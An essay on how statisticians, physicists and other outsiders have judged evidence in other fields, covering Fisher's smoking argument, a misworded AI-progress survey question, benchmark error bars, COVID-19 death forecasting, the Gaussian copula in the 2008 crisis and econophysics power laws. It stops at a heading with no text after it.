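R. A. Fisher, who did as much as anyone to create modern statistics, made a sound criticism of the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, but went wrong when he moved on to claims about the disease itself. By the late 1950s, nineteen studies had found that smokers got more lung cancer. Fisher (1958) replied in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* that these studies had only repeated the same kind of evidence. If smoking and cancer go together, smoking may cause cancer, cancer may cause smoking, or something else may cause both. An experiment that assigned people to smoke at random would exclude the last two explanations, but researchers cannot order people to smoke.

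This was logically correct. Fisher also proposed alternative explanations. In other writings, he pointed out that identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins, which suggested that genes influence smoking. If the same genes made people prone to lung cancer, smokers would get more of it even if cigarettes were harmless. He also thought slight lung inflammation, years before a cancer appears, might make people want to smoke.

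Fisher's best evidence concerned inhaling. In an early study by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, a smaller share of the lung cancer patients than of the other patients said they inhaled. Heavy smokers in Britain were more likely both to inhale and to get cancer, so the cancer patients would be expected to include a larger share of inhalers even if inhaling itself had no effect. Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question. Fisher complained, with some justice, that they then left the question out of their survey of 40,000 doctors, who would have understood it.

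The statistician Jerome Cornfield answered the genetic argument in 1959, together with five cancer researchers. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce the figures. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₂ of non-smokers carry the gene, the ratio of the two groups' risks is

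R = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₂(k − 1)].

However large k is, R is smaller than p₁/p₂. So if smokers have R times the risk of non-smokers, the gene must be more than R times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The gene must also multiply the risk by at least R.

Burney (1959), the US Surgeon General, gave yearly lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers and 166 for people who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day, which is about 24 times as high. If a gene alone explained this difference and 5 per cent of non-smokers carried it, more than 100 per cent of heavy smokers would have to carry it, which is impossible. If 2 per cent of non-smokers and 80 per cent of heavy smokers carried it, the gene would have to multiply the risk by about 71. The resemblance between twins was not evidence of a genetic effect that large.

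The inequality doesn't rule out such a gene, but other medical evidence made it even less plausible. Burney reports that people who quit smoking became less likely to get lung cancer, especially after ten years or more, although quitting doesn't change anyone's genes. Fisher could have replied that people without the gene found it easier to quit. Lung cancer had also become much more common within a few decades, too quickly for a change in the population's genes to be the cause.

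Fisher and Cornfield were both statisticians, so a lack of statistical training does not explain Fisher's mistake. Anyone who understands experiments can point out that an association does not prove a cause, but judging whether a gene is a likely explanation takes evidence about the gene, the disease and the people who stop smoking. Fisher also objected to public warnings, because he thought it wrong to frighten perhaps a hundred million smokers without being certain of the danger. Statistics alone cannot settle that question, which requires weighing the harm of warning people too early against the harm of warning them too late. Fisher did call it "perfectly rational" for a smoker to give up as insurance against a danger nobody could measure.

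A critic who says that a result does not follow generally needs to find only one faulty step, while someone who says what is true has to account for all the evidence, including evidence the original authors never mentioned. Baggerly and Coombes mostly argued that results did not follow. When they went further and said that the method failed, they had run it themselves.

### A misreported question about AI progress

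A similar correction in AI began with readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid), at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

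A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mismatch. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who has also criticised the model behind the AI 2027 scenario, then worked through it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Imagine an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23 per cent likely. The expert also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that most panellists will recognise rapid progress if it happens, and a 20 per cent chance that they will wrongly report it if it doesn't. The probability that most of them choose "rapid" is then

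(0.23 × 0.9) + (0.77 × 0.2) = 0.36,

which is well above the expert's own 23 per cent.

The organisers actually asked the expert to predict what share of panellists would choose "rapid". Suppose the expert expects 90 per cent to choose it if progress is rapid and 20 per cent otherwise. Under squared-error scoring, which the organisers used, the best answer is the probability-weighted average, 36 per cent. Under absolute-error scoring, it would be 20 per cent, the share in the more likely case. So the same belief can produce different answers, and nobody can work back from an answer to the belief.

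The institute corrected the report's wording to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This fixes the description but not the data, because some people probably answered the question they expected to see. One superforecaster on the panel said he had done so. titotal recommends asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that the organisers can score.

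The institute's Ezra Karger defended asking forecasters about the panel's future votes. He said people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, and a vote at least provides a way to score the forecasts. He also said the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several kinds of evidence. titotal accepted that the criticism concerned only one of 18 questions, though it was one of the few about AI progress in general.

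Finding the error took careful reading and some knowledge of probability, but hardly any knowledge of AI. Bouchard also made a criticism that was harder to establish. The "slow" scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher, and Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching that scenario's abilities by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. That is a forecast about robots and software, and the fact that Bouchard was right about the survey's wording is no reason to trust it more than anyone else's forecast.

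### Error bars and the meaning of AI benchmarks

Much of the evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that researchers should treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from all the questions they might have asked. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly then has a standard error of

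√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 79 per cent, so a rival's score of 74 is weak evidence that the rival is better.

Researchers can measure the gap between the models more precisely with the same test by comparing their answers question by question. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the first model alone answers two correctly, the second alone answers six, and they both succeed or both fail on the other 92. The standard error of the second model's four-point lead is then 2.8 points, compared with 6.3 if each model had taken a separate test of 100 questions. The lead could still be luck, but the same pattern of answers on four times as many questions would make it fairly convincing.

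Other tests provide less information than their number of questions suggests. A reading test may ask five questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping can more than triple the standard error on some popular benchmarks. An analyst can make all these corrections without knowing how a language model works.

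A reviewer needs more subject knowledge to judge whether a benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 16 per cent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, and about half of the benchmarks aimed at abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without defining them clearly. One of their examples is a set of problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show how a model would cope with awkward ones. A reviewer has to know something about how people write exams to notice this.

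Adding questions to ForecastBench would narrow its error bars but would not fix this kind of problem, because copying the market price would still earn a good score on some of the questions.

None of these criticisms shows that AI is less capable than its scores suggest. A benchmark with errors in its answer key can mark a correct solution wrong, and a small sample of questions is as likely to be unusually hard for a model as unusually easy. Someone who finds wide error bars has good reason to doubt a claim that one model beats another, but would need other evidence to say that AI progress is slow.

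## Physicists and engineers forecasting COVID-19

Predicting how many people will die in a pandemic is harder than finding a faulty step in another field's paper, which is all a statistician has to do to correct it. People from physics, engineering and software made such predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the United States, one project collected their forecasts every week and scored them the same way as epidemiologists' forecasts.

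A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Hub was open to all data scientists and research teams. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, they could use any information or code, and by May 2022 the Hub had collected forecasts from 110 models. Teams predicted, among other things, how many deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks. The Hub combined their predictions into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC published.

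### The interval score and the baseline

Teams gave ranges as well as single numbers. If a team's 50 per cent interval for a state is 40 to 60 deaths, it thinks the true number is as likely to fall inside that range as outside it. The score for one interval is

interval score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses it,

where α is the probability of a miss (0.5 for a 50 per cent interval, 0.05 for a 95 per cent one). Lower is better. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, give the example of an interval of 40 to 60 when the outcome is 30. The width is 20 and the miss is 10, so the score is 20 + (4 × 10) = 60. A more cautious team with an interval of 20 to 80 would also score 60, all of it for width. If the outcome had been 50, the first team would have scored 20 and the second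 still 60. A narrow interval therefore pays off only if it misses rarely or by little.

The Hub used a weighted average of this score over 11 intervals, together with the error of the team's middle estimate. Bracher, Ray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) that this is a proper score, meaning a team can expect to do best by reporting what it believes. The Brier score has the same property. Epidemic forecasters still treat the weighted score as their standard, according to *EpiFlow* (2026).

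Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Two of these, the ensemble and a naive baseline, were the Hub's own. The baseline predicted the same number of deaths as in the latest week, with a range based on past week-to-week changes. The researchers divided each model's score by the baseline's and adjusted for the difficulty of the weeks and states it covered. A relative score of 0.80 means 20 per cent less error than the baseline. Of the 26 models from outside teams, 17 beat the baseline and nine did not.

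The ensemble had the best score, 0.61. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, although it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. From late July 2020 it was just the median of the teams' forecasts.

### Entrants from outside epidemiology

The table shows some of the entrants. The last column gives the percentage of outcomes that fell inside each model's 95 per cent intervals. This figure should be close to 95.

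| Forecaster | Relative score | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass researchers in computer science and public health | 0.63 | 93% |
| Dean Karlen, particle physicist | 0.64 | 86% |
| Oliver Wyman, management consultancy | 0.72 | 82% |
| Steve McConnell, author on software estimation | 0.74 | 80% |
| Northeastern University's epidemic modelling laboratory | 0.77 | 71% |
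| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) | 0.79 | 59% |
| Columbia University's environmental health department | 0.92 | 72% |
| Johns Hopkins infectious disease group | 0.99 | 82% |
| Naive baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| University of Michigan physicists and epidemiologists | 1.18 | 63% |
| UCLA computer scientists | 1.37 | 31% |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 3.17 | 87% |

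Seven individual models scored 0.75 or better. Besides the four in the table, they came from computer scientists at Georgia Tech, electrical engineers at the University of Southern California and systems engineers at Johns Hopkins. Outsiders could clearly compete, but this is weak evidence that they were better than epidemiologists, partly because a person's department is a poor guide to what they know. The Johns Hopkins engineers, for example, belonged to the centre that compiled the death counts all the teams were forecasting, and the consultants included people from their firm's health practice. Cramer and colleagues also left out models with fewer than 47 weeks of forecasts, so outsiders who soon gave up do not appear. The London team's very poor score probably comes from a few very large errors, since its intervals usually contained the outcome.

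Karlen, who works at the University of Victoria in Canada, came within 0.01 of the best individual model. His *Characterizing the spread of CoViD-19* (2020) describes a simple model of infection in which the transmission rate stays constant for long periods and changes on a few dates. To estimate the time between becoming contagious and dying, he fitted the model to each US state separately, discarded states whose estimates were too far from the rest, and took a weighted average. Physicists combine measurements from different experiments in a similar way. That skill carried over, but he also needed an epidemic model to apply it to. A background in physics didn't guarantee accurate forecasts, since the Michigan physicists did worse than the baseline even with epidemiologists on their team.

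McConnell had spent most of his career analysing data on software projects, including estimates of how long they would take. In *#CovidComplete*, McConnell (2020) says that his techniques for noisy data and uncertain estimates all applied to COVID-19. He forecast deaths two weeks ahead by multiplying the number of positive tests by the share of people who die after testing positive, then extended the trend for another two weeks. The calculation is easy, but he had to learn a good deal about the data first. Reported deaths were typically 57 per cent of the trend on Sundays and 132 per cent on Wednesdays. Early in the pandemic there were 10 to 20 infections for every positive test, but by October 2020 only 3 to 5. He could also learn from the other teams, who discussed the week's forecasts in a call every Tuesday.

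McConnell calls any forecast beyond four weeks speculation, but he also said that a longer-range forecast by IHME, a health research institute at the University of Washington, was "not going to happen", because it required an average of 1,800 deaths a day for 115 days. By 9 October the United States had reported 212,840 deaths. At the end of December, the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) put the likely total by 23 January at 383,000 to 424,000, or an average of 1,600 to 2,000 deaths a day since 9 October. A surge very like the one he had ruled out was under way, but later than IHME had predicted.

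The data scientist Youyang Gu is missing from the table because he stopped forecasting deaths in October 2020. He was 26 when he began and had degrees in computer science and mathematics but no formal training in medicine or epidemiology, according to NDTV (2021). *Evaluating probabilistic COVID19 forecasts under partial missingness* (Bracher, 2020) compared 12 models between May and August 2020, and Gu's was the best of the ten from individual teams. On the table's scale, his model scored about 0.58, compared with 0.51 for the ensemble, 0.66 for the UMass model and 1.34 for the Johns Hopkins infectious disease group. Its lead over the baseline is unlikely to be due to chance, though its lead over the UMass model easily could be (p = 0.27).

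Gu borrowed much of the subject knowledge he lacked. His program simulated people infecting one another, using published estimates of how long the virus incubates and how long people stay infectious. He then used machine learning to adjust the remaining numbers until the simulation matched reported deaths. He also checked his forecasts against other teams' every week in *Historical Performance* (2020), where he warns that a simple baseline outperformed many models over short periods. The Hub gave every team this kind of prompt feedback.

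Gu's later forecasts looked much further ahead. In February 2021 he predicted a return to normal that summer, but the Delta variant then caused another wave of deaths. He had stopped forecasting in early March to let "the other modelers and experts do their work", as MIT Technology Review's *Lessons from the pandemic's superstar data scientist, Youyang Gu* (2021) reports.

### Fitted curves and models of transmission

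Forecasters can predict the course of an epidemic by fitting a curve to past deaths and extending it, or by modeling how people infect each other. The simplest transmission model, which epidemiologists call an SIR model, divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people.

Imagine a city of a million people in which 50,000 have caught a disease, including 10,000 who are infectious this week. Each person is infectious for one week, nobody catches the disease twice, and R is the number of people each would infect if everyone else were susceptible. Then

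new infections next week = R × (susceptible people / population) × infections this week.

While people stay at home, R is 0.7. After three weeks they go back to work and R rises to 1.5. The curve in the last column of the table is fitted to the first three weeks and falls by 34 per cent a week.

| Week | R | Infections | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 6,650 | 6,600 |
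| 2 | 0.7 | 4,390 | 4,360 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2,890 | 2,870 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4,050 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5,670 | 1,250 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 7,870 | 830 |

The curve fits the first three weeks almost perfectly, but by week 6 it is too low by a factor of more than nine. Someone using the SIR model would at least have known that 94 per cent of the city could still catch the disease in week 3, and so that the decline depended on people staying at home. The model makes the assumption about behaviour explicit, but a forecaster who assumed that R would stay at 0.7 would still have made the same mistake.

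Michael Levitt, a Stanford biophysicist who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, noticed in February 2020 that deaths in China were growing more slowly, and he predicted a total of about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths. By 16 March China had reported 80,298 cases and 3,245 deaths, according to Thrive Global. Levitt later fit outbreaks with Gompertz curves, in which the growth rate of total deaths shrinks by the same proportion every day. Such a curve always levels off, so it can describe the end of one wave but can't represent a second wave.

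On 25 July 2020 Levitt predicted that COVID-19 in the United States would be "done" in four weeks, with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. To his credit, he made the prediction testable by saying that weekly deaths from all causes would return to normal by then. After the date had passed, he told UnHerd that weekly deaths were still about 5,000 above the usual 55,000, and that his mistake was to give a number instead of a range. He still did not expect a substantial winter wave. The CDC's forecast of total deaths by late January was more than twice his limit of 170,000.

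Adding an uncertainty range to the same curve would probably not have fixed the prediction, because the main error was to assume that the decline would continue whatever people did. China kept strict controls in place until the outbreak was nearly over, so the conditions that produced the curve lasted. In the United States, most people had never been infected, and they could start meeting again at any time.

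Specialists made a similar mistake. IHME's first US forecast, in March 2020, also relied on curve fitting. It predicted about 81,000 deaths through August, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000, according to IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled*. The country had reached about 160,000 deaths by the start of August. IHME later adopted a transmission model, the one that scored 0.79 on the Hub.

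Curves can still work well over a few weeks. McConnell estimated that deaths occurred an average of about 18 days after infection, so many of the people who will die in the next fortnight are already infected, and a change in behaviour now cannot prevent that. The Hub's best models included both transmission models and models that mostly extended trends. Rahmandad and colleagues sorted 61 models by type in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, and Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan (2023) summarise the results in *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models*. Models that did not simulate transmission did better at first than transmission models that did not update their estimate of the current state of the epidemic, but the ranking changed after four or five weeks. Transmission models that did update this estimate performed better on average at both short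 and long range.

Every method became less accurate the further ahead it forecast. Cramer and colleagues found that errors were 76 per cent larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all the states, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as their one-week errors. Even over short periods, models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, so they were least reliable when a warning would have been most useful. Dautel and colleagues tested how well four models, including Gu's, predicted the peaks of state epidemics. Three to six weeks ahead, the most accurate model usually predicted the date of the peak to within about 15 days, but errors in the height of the peak were generally around 50 per cent.

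### What closing schools does

The Hub asked teams what would happen, allowing for every possible change in policy, not what would happen if a state closed its schools. It could not have scored answers to the second question in the same way, because nobody can observe the same state in the same month both with its schools open and with them closed.

Suppose that R in the imaginary city had fallen from 1.5 to 0.7 in a week when the schools closed and frightened people stopped going to restaurants. One forecaster thinks the schools account for 0.6 of the fall, and another thinks they account for 0.1. As long as nothing changes, the two make identical forecasts and get identical scores. In week 3 the city considers reopening only the schools. The first forecaster expects R to rise to 1.3 and infections to grow by 22 per cent a week. The second expects R to be 0.8 and infections to keep falling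 by 25 per cent a week. Their records can't show which of them to believe. Deciding between them would require evidence about how children catch and pass on the virus, or a comparison of similar places that made different decisions.

McConnell hoped that forecasts would help people judge policies by showing whether deaths were higher or lower than the data had suggested. But if deaths were lower than forecast after a school closure, the difference might be due to the closure, the empty restaurants or an error in the forecast.

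Some specialists had built their models to answer policy questions, and the Hub's scores do not measure how well a model does that. The Johns Hopkins infectious disease group, which barely beat the baseline, had designed its model to compare scenarios. Imperial College London warned early on that as many as 2 million people in the US would die if nobody acted to stop the virus. NDTV counts this among the predictions that were far off, but people did act, so we can't use the actual number of deaths to judge whether the warning was correct.

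The physicist Robert May took a much slower route into epidemiology and worked on policy questions. He was a professor of theoretical physics in Sydney when he became interested in the mathematics of ecology, and in 1973 he moved to Princeton as a professor of zoology. By the end of the 1970s he was studying infectious diseases with Roy Anderson, a parasite specialist at Imperial College. They worked together for years and published a standard textbook in 1991. Alessandro Vespignani, who leads the Northeastern laboratory in the table, also trained as a physicist and had studied epidemics for about two decades before COVID-19. Both began as outsiders but had become specialists by the time governments needed them.

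Anderson and May's work on rubella, or German measles, illustrates what this took. If a vaccination programme reaches only some children, the virus spreads more slowly and the others catch it later in life. In a simple version of their model, vaccinating a share p of children raises the average age at infection from A to roughly A/(1 − p), so vaccinating half of them would raise it from 10 to about 20. Rubella is usually mild in children but can severely harm a baby if the mother catches it early in pregnancy, so a programme that reaches too few children can do more harm than no programme, even though it reduces the number of infections.

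## Physicists and mathematicians in finance and economics

Levitt's forecast for the United States failed when people changed their behaviour. In finance, the model itself may lead people to change their behaviour, because anyone who knows how others price a loan can profit from their mistakes. Physicists and mathematicians have nonetheless worked in finance for decades. They have had one famous failure, a formula that many people blame for the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and one famous success, the investment firm Renaissance Technologies.

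### The Gaussian copula

A bank that has made two loans usually has some idea how likely each borrower is to default (stop paying). It also needs to know how likely both are to default, which it can't work out from the separate risks alone. If each borrower has a 5 per cent risk, the chance that both default could be anything from zero to 5 per cent.

*On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) took its solution from actuarial mathematics. David Li had a master's degree in actuarial science and a doctorate in statistics, and had gone to work for a bank. Actuaries who price annuities for couples know that people tend to die sooner after losing a spouse. A former teaching colleague of Li's was modelling this "broken heart" effect with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. Allowing for the effect lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5 per cent,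 according to *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014). Li saw that a default is like the death of a company and that the same mathematics would apply.

In the Gaussian version, each borrower gets a score from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and defaults if the score falls below a threshold. For a 5 per cent risk the threshold is −1.645, because 5 per cent of scores are lower than that. The chance that both borrowers default is

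P(both default) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(q₁), Φ⁻¹(q₂); ρ),

where q₁ and q₂ are the two default risks, Φ⁻¹ converts a risk into its threshold, and Φ₂ is the probability that two scores with correlation ρ both fall below their thresholds.

The table shows the results for loans that each have a 5 per cent risk of default. The last column is for a very large pool of such loans, a case the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek had worked out by 1991. In a large pool the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so half of them default only if the economy is bad enough to push a typical borrower below the threshold. This has probability Φ(−1.645/√ρ), where Φ(x) is the share of normal scores below x.

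| Correlation ρ | Both of two loans default | At least half of a large pool defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.37% | 0.00001% |
| 0.3 | 0.71% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 1.22% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.96% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.19% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

A bank that assumes a correlation of 0.1 when the true correlation is 0.5 underestimates the risk of a double default by a factor of about three, and the risk of disaster in the pool by a factor of about 100,000.

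### A correlation of 0.3 for mortgages

Banks used such models mainly for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To create one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything. The senior tranche can therefore be much safer than the underlying loans or bonds, as long as few of these default together.

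In 2001 the rating agency Standard & Poor's introduced a simpler model of the same family. For two securities backed by the same kind of mortgage, it used a correlation of 0.3, the same as for two companies in the same industry. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, report that such figures were largely a matter of judgment because there was little data. The agencies did have historical records of how often mortgages defaulted, but the records for subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, went back only to the 1990s, and house prices had risen almost continuously since then.

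While house prices are rising, a borrower who loses their job can sell the house and repay the loan. Defaults are then rare and mostly due to individual bad luck, so they look nearly independent. When prices fall across the country, borrowers can no longer count on selling, and many default at once. Data from years of rising prices contain hardly any sign of this.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, simulated 40 CDOs, each backed by a pool of 100 bonds, with a 5 per cent default risk for each bond and a correlation of 0.2 within each pool. The senior tranche, which made up 88 per cent of each CDO, was rated AAA, the top rating. They then pooled the middle tranches of all 40 CDOs and divided the new pool into tranches. CDOs of mortgage securities often had this double structure, because the securities were already tranches of a pool of mortgages. Even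 the middle tranche of the second round was rated AAA. But when the correlation was 0.6 instead of 0.2, the amount its investors could expect to get back fell by a quarter. When the correlation stayed at 0.2 and the default risk was 10 per cent instead of 5, it fell by half.

The agencies got other important numbers wrong besides the correlation. An investment firm found in 2007 that a model at Fitch, another rating agency, assumed that house prices would always rise. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) describes how the agencies also evaluated these CDOs in two separate steps. One group rated the mortgage securities, and another rated the CDO much as if it contained company debt. Of 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that the bank Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, 27 later fell to "junk". Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and the insurer AIG lost a total of about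 $115 billion on such CDOs.

### Li's warnings and the users' share of the blame

Li had warned about his model two years before the crisis, saying that the most dangerous part "is when people believe everything coming out of it" (Whitehouse, 2005, *How a Formula Ignited Market That Burned Some Big Investors*). He also said that it relied on a snapshot of investors' views of each company's risk and ignored how those views change.

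Some hedge funds had just lost money in this way. A fund could agree to cover the first $10 million of losses on a pool of company debt in return for $3.5 million up front and $500,000 a year. To offset the risk, it bought protection on a safer tranche for $415,000 a year, using the model to calculate how much it needed. The calculation assumed that the default risks of all the companies would rise and fall together. In May 2005 Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford, while the outlook for most other companies hardly changed. The up-front price of covering the first losses rose to $6.5 million, so the fund was down about $3 million, and its protection on the safer tranche gained little. Whitehouse thinks the model was not really at fault, because its main purpose was to price tranches and users could have changed the assumption.

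In *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for bringing down the financial system, but MacKenzie and Spears disagree. When the crisis began, the rating agencies had only partly moved from the older models to Li's version, and the investment banks' specialists already distrusted it. Four of the five specialists who discussed the model with the researchers before the crisis were critical of it. One reason was that to match market prices they had to assume different correlations for different tranches of the same pool, which makes no sense if the correlation is a property of the pool. They kept using the model because their accountants and risk managers expected it, and because it let traders immediately book the profit on a ten-year deal and collect bonuses on it.

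The evidence supports Li on the main point, since many users knew the model's faults and had reasons to ignore them. But even a careful user could not have made it reliable for subprime mortgages, because nobody had the data to estimate the correlation between defaults. Li's paper notes that defaults become more common in recessions, but the formula needs a numerical value for the correlation, and estimating it takes knowledge of borrowers and house prices.

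### Renaissance Technologies

The mathematician Jim Simons was a codebreaker during the Cold War and founded Renaissance in 1982. He avoided hiring Wall Street veterans and looked instead for mathematicians and scientists who could find patterns in data that predicted price changes (Fortune, 2024). The podcast Acquired reports that none of the founders or early employees had a background in investing, and that the firm returned 66 per cent a year before fees.

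They could do without that background partly because a trading rule that makes many short trades is easy to test. Suppose a rule correctly predicts a price's direction 51 per cent of the time. After n independent trades, the standard error of its success rate is about √(0.25/n). With 100 trades that is 5 percentage points, too large to distinguish the rule from a coin toss. With 100,000 trades it is 0.16 points, and the one-point advantage is more than six standard errors. A firm with enough well-organised data and computing power, which Harvard's *Renaissance Technologies* describes as essential, can test thousands of rules on past prices and drop those that stop working. This is a statistical form of the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for intuition. A person estimating how mortgages behave in a housing crash may wait decades for one observation.

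Renaissance is only one firm, and we hear about it because it succeeded. If 1,000 funds had no skill and each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about one would beat it ten years in a row. Such luck is a poor explanation for returns as high as Renaissance's. But to learn whether scientists generally do better than finance professionals, we would need the results of every fund that scientists started, including those that lost money and closed.

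### What econophysicists claimed about power laws

In the 1990s, many physicists began to study markets and economies with the tools they used for magnets, turbulence and gases, and called the field econophysics. Their most characteristic claim was that many economic quantities follow power laws, in which the frequency of a value x is proportional to

x⁻ᵃ,

so that values twice as large are 2ᵃ times as rare. Bouchaud (2026), in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, gives the main examples. A small share of people hold a large share of all wealth, following a pattern named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Firm sizes follow Zipf's law, in which a is about 2, so there are about ten times as many firms with over 1,000 employees as with over 10,000.

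Returns on shares and other assets also have "fat tails", meaning that extreme changes are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. If daily changes in a share index were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, a fall of more than 5 per cent would happen about once in 14,000 years. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot pointed out the fat tails in 1963. The distributions he proposed predict too many very large changes, but Bouchaud and most others in the field think he was right about the main point.

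Power laws excited physicists because matter follows them at a critical point, such as the temperature where a magnet loses its magnetism. Very different materials have the same exponents at their critical points, so the microscopic details hardly matter. If markets were similar, a physicist might understand them without knowing much about banks or companies.

### Four criticisms and a reply

In 2006 the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod published a critique, "Worrying Trends in Econophysics". Some of them were well-known critics of standard economics, so they were not writing to defend it. *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011) quotes their four concerns: econophysicists did not know earlier work in economics, resisted rigorous statistics, believed too readily in universal laws, and borrowed unsuitable models from physics.

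They were most worried about models in which people exchange money but produce nothing. In a gas, molecules exchange energy when they collide, and the total stays the same. Some econophysicists treated people who trade money in the same way, and obtained unequal distributions of wealth. But a baker who turns £1 of flour into £3 of bread adds £2 of income that nobody else lost. Models that leave this out can't explain how incomes arise in an industrial economy.

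The physicist Joseph McCauley agrees with part of this. In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, he calls the conservation of money "a silly assumption", because banks create and destroy money through credit, but says that most leading research groups didn't make that assumption. He also accepts that physicists had no good reason to expect universal exponents. In financial markets the exponents range from about 2 to 7, so doubling the size of a price change makes it from 4 to 128 times as rare, depending on the market.

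McCauley refused to take lessons from economists about production, because he thought their models of it had no more empirical support than their models of exchange. He advised physicists to read economics mainly to avoid repeating its mistakes. He also defended his group's statistics, arguing that economists choose a model first and force the data to fit it, whereas his group starts from the data and works out a model. This is his weakest argument, because he admits that many models can fit the same limited data, so starting from the data doesn't show which one is right.

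### Testing for a power law

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and researchers often claimed to have found one because their points looked straight. Gallegati and colleagues objected that a lognormal distribution can look much the same. Such a distribution results when, for example, a fortune grows or shrinks by a random percentage every year. Its graph on the same axes is curved, but the curve is hard to see over a limited range.

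Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, developed a proper test. The first step is to estimate the exponent from the n values above some minimum:

a = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min).

The researcher then measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted power law, and generates many artificial datasets from that power law. If fewer than a tenth of these have a gap as large as the gap in the real data, the power law is a poor explanation of the data. Otherwise it remains possible, and the researcher compares it with alternatives such as the lognormal.

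They tried this on 24 datasets that other researchers had thought followed power laws, and firmly ruled out a power law for seven. One of the seven was the wealth of the 400 richest Americans, the sort of data for which Pareto's law is best known. The result shows that a straight-looking graph was too little evidence for the exact law, though it doesn't make wealth any less concentrated. A statistician could reach this result without knowing any economics.

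Bouchaud still defends what he calls "eye-balling statistics" as a way to find patterns before anyone has a theory. This is a reasonable first step, and one of the patterns has proved useful to economists. Xavier Gabaix showed that when a few firms are enormous, their individual troubles do not average out and can move a whole economy. Others can test this explanation with data on the largest firms.

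Bouchaud's *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) is the most recent broad assessment of the field's economic models. He runs research at a hedge fund, so he is unlikely to be biased against them. The paper describes models in which crashes and recessions arise without any large outside shock. In the simplest, people decide whether to visit a restaurant, and they prefer busy ones. At the same price, the restaurant may be full or nearly empty, depending on its history. The equation comes from the physics of magnets, though Bouchaud notes that researchers on consumer choice have rediscovered it many times. He calls such models plausible scenarios and says there is "no smoking gun", meaning no precise prediction that the data clearly confirm. He also argues that the burden of proof should be on economists who assume that economies settle quickly into equilibrium. Olivier Blanchard, a leading economist,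 conceded after 2008 that his profession had underestimated how close the economy was to serious malfunction.

### When people react to the model

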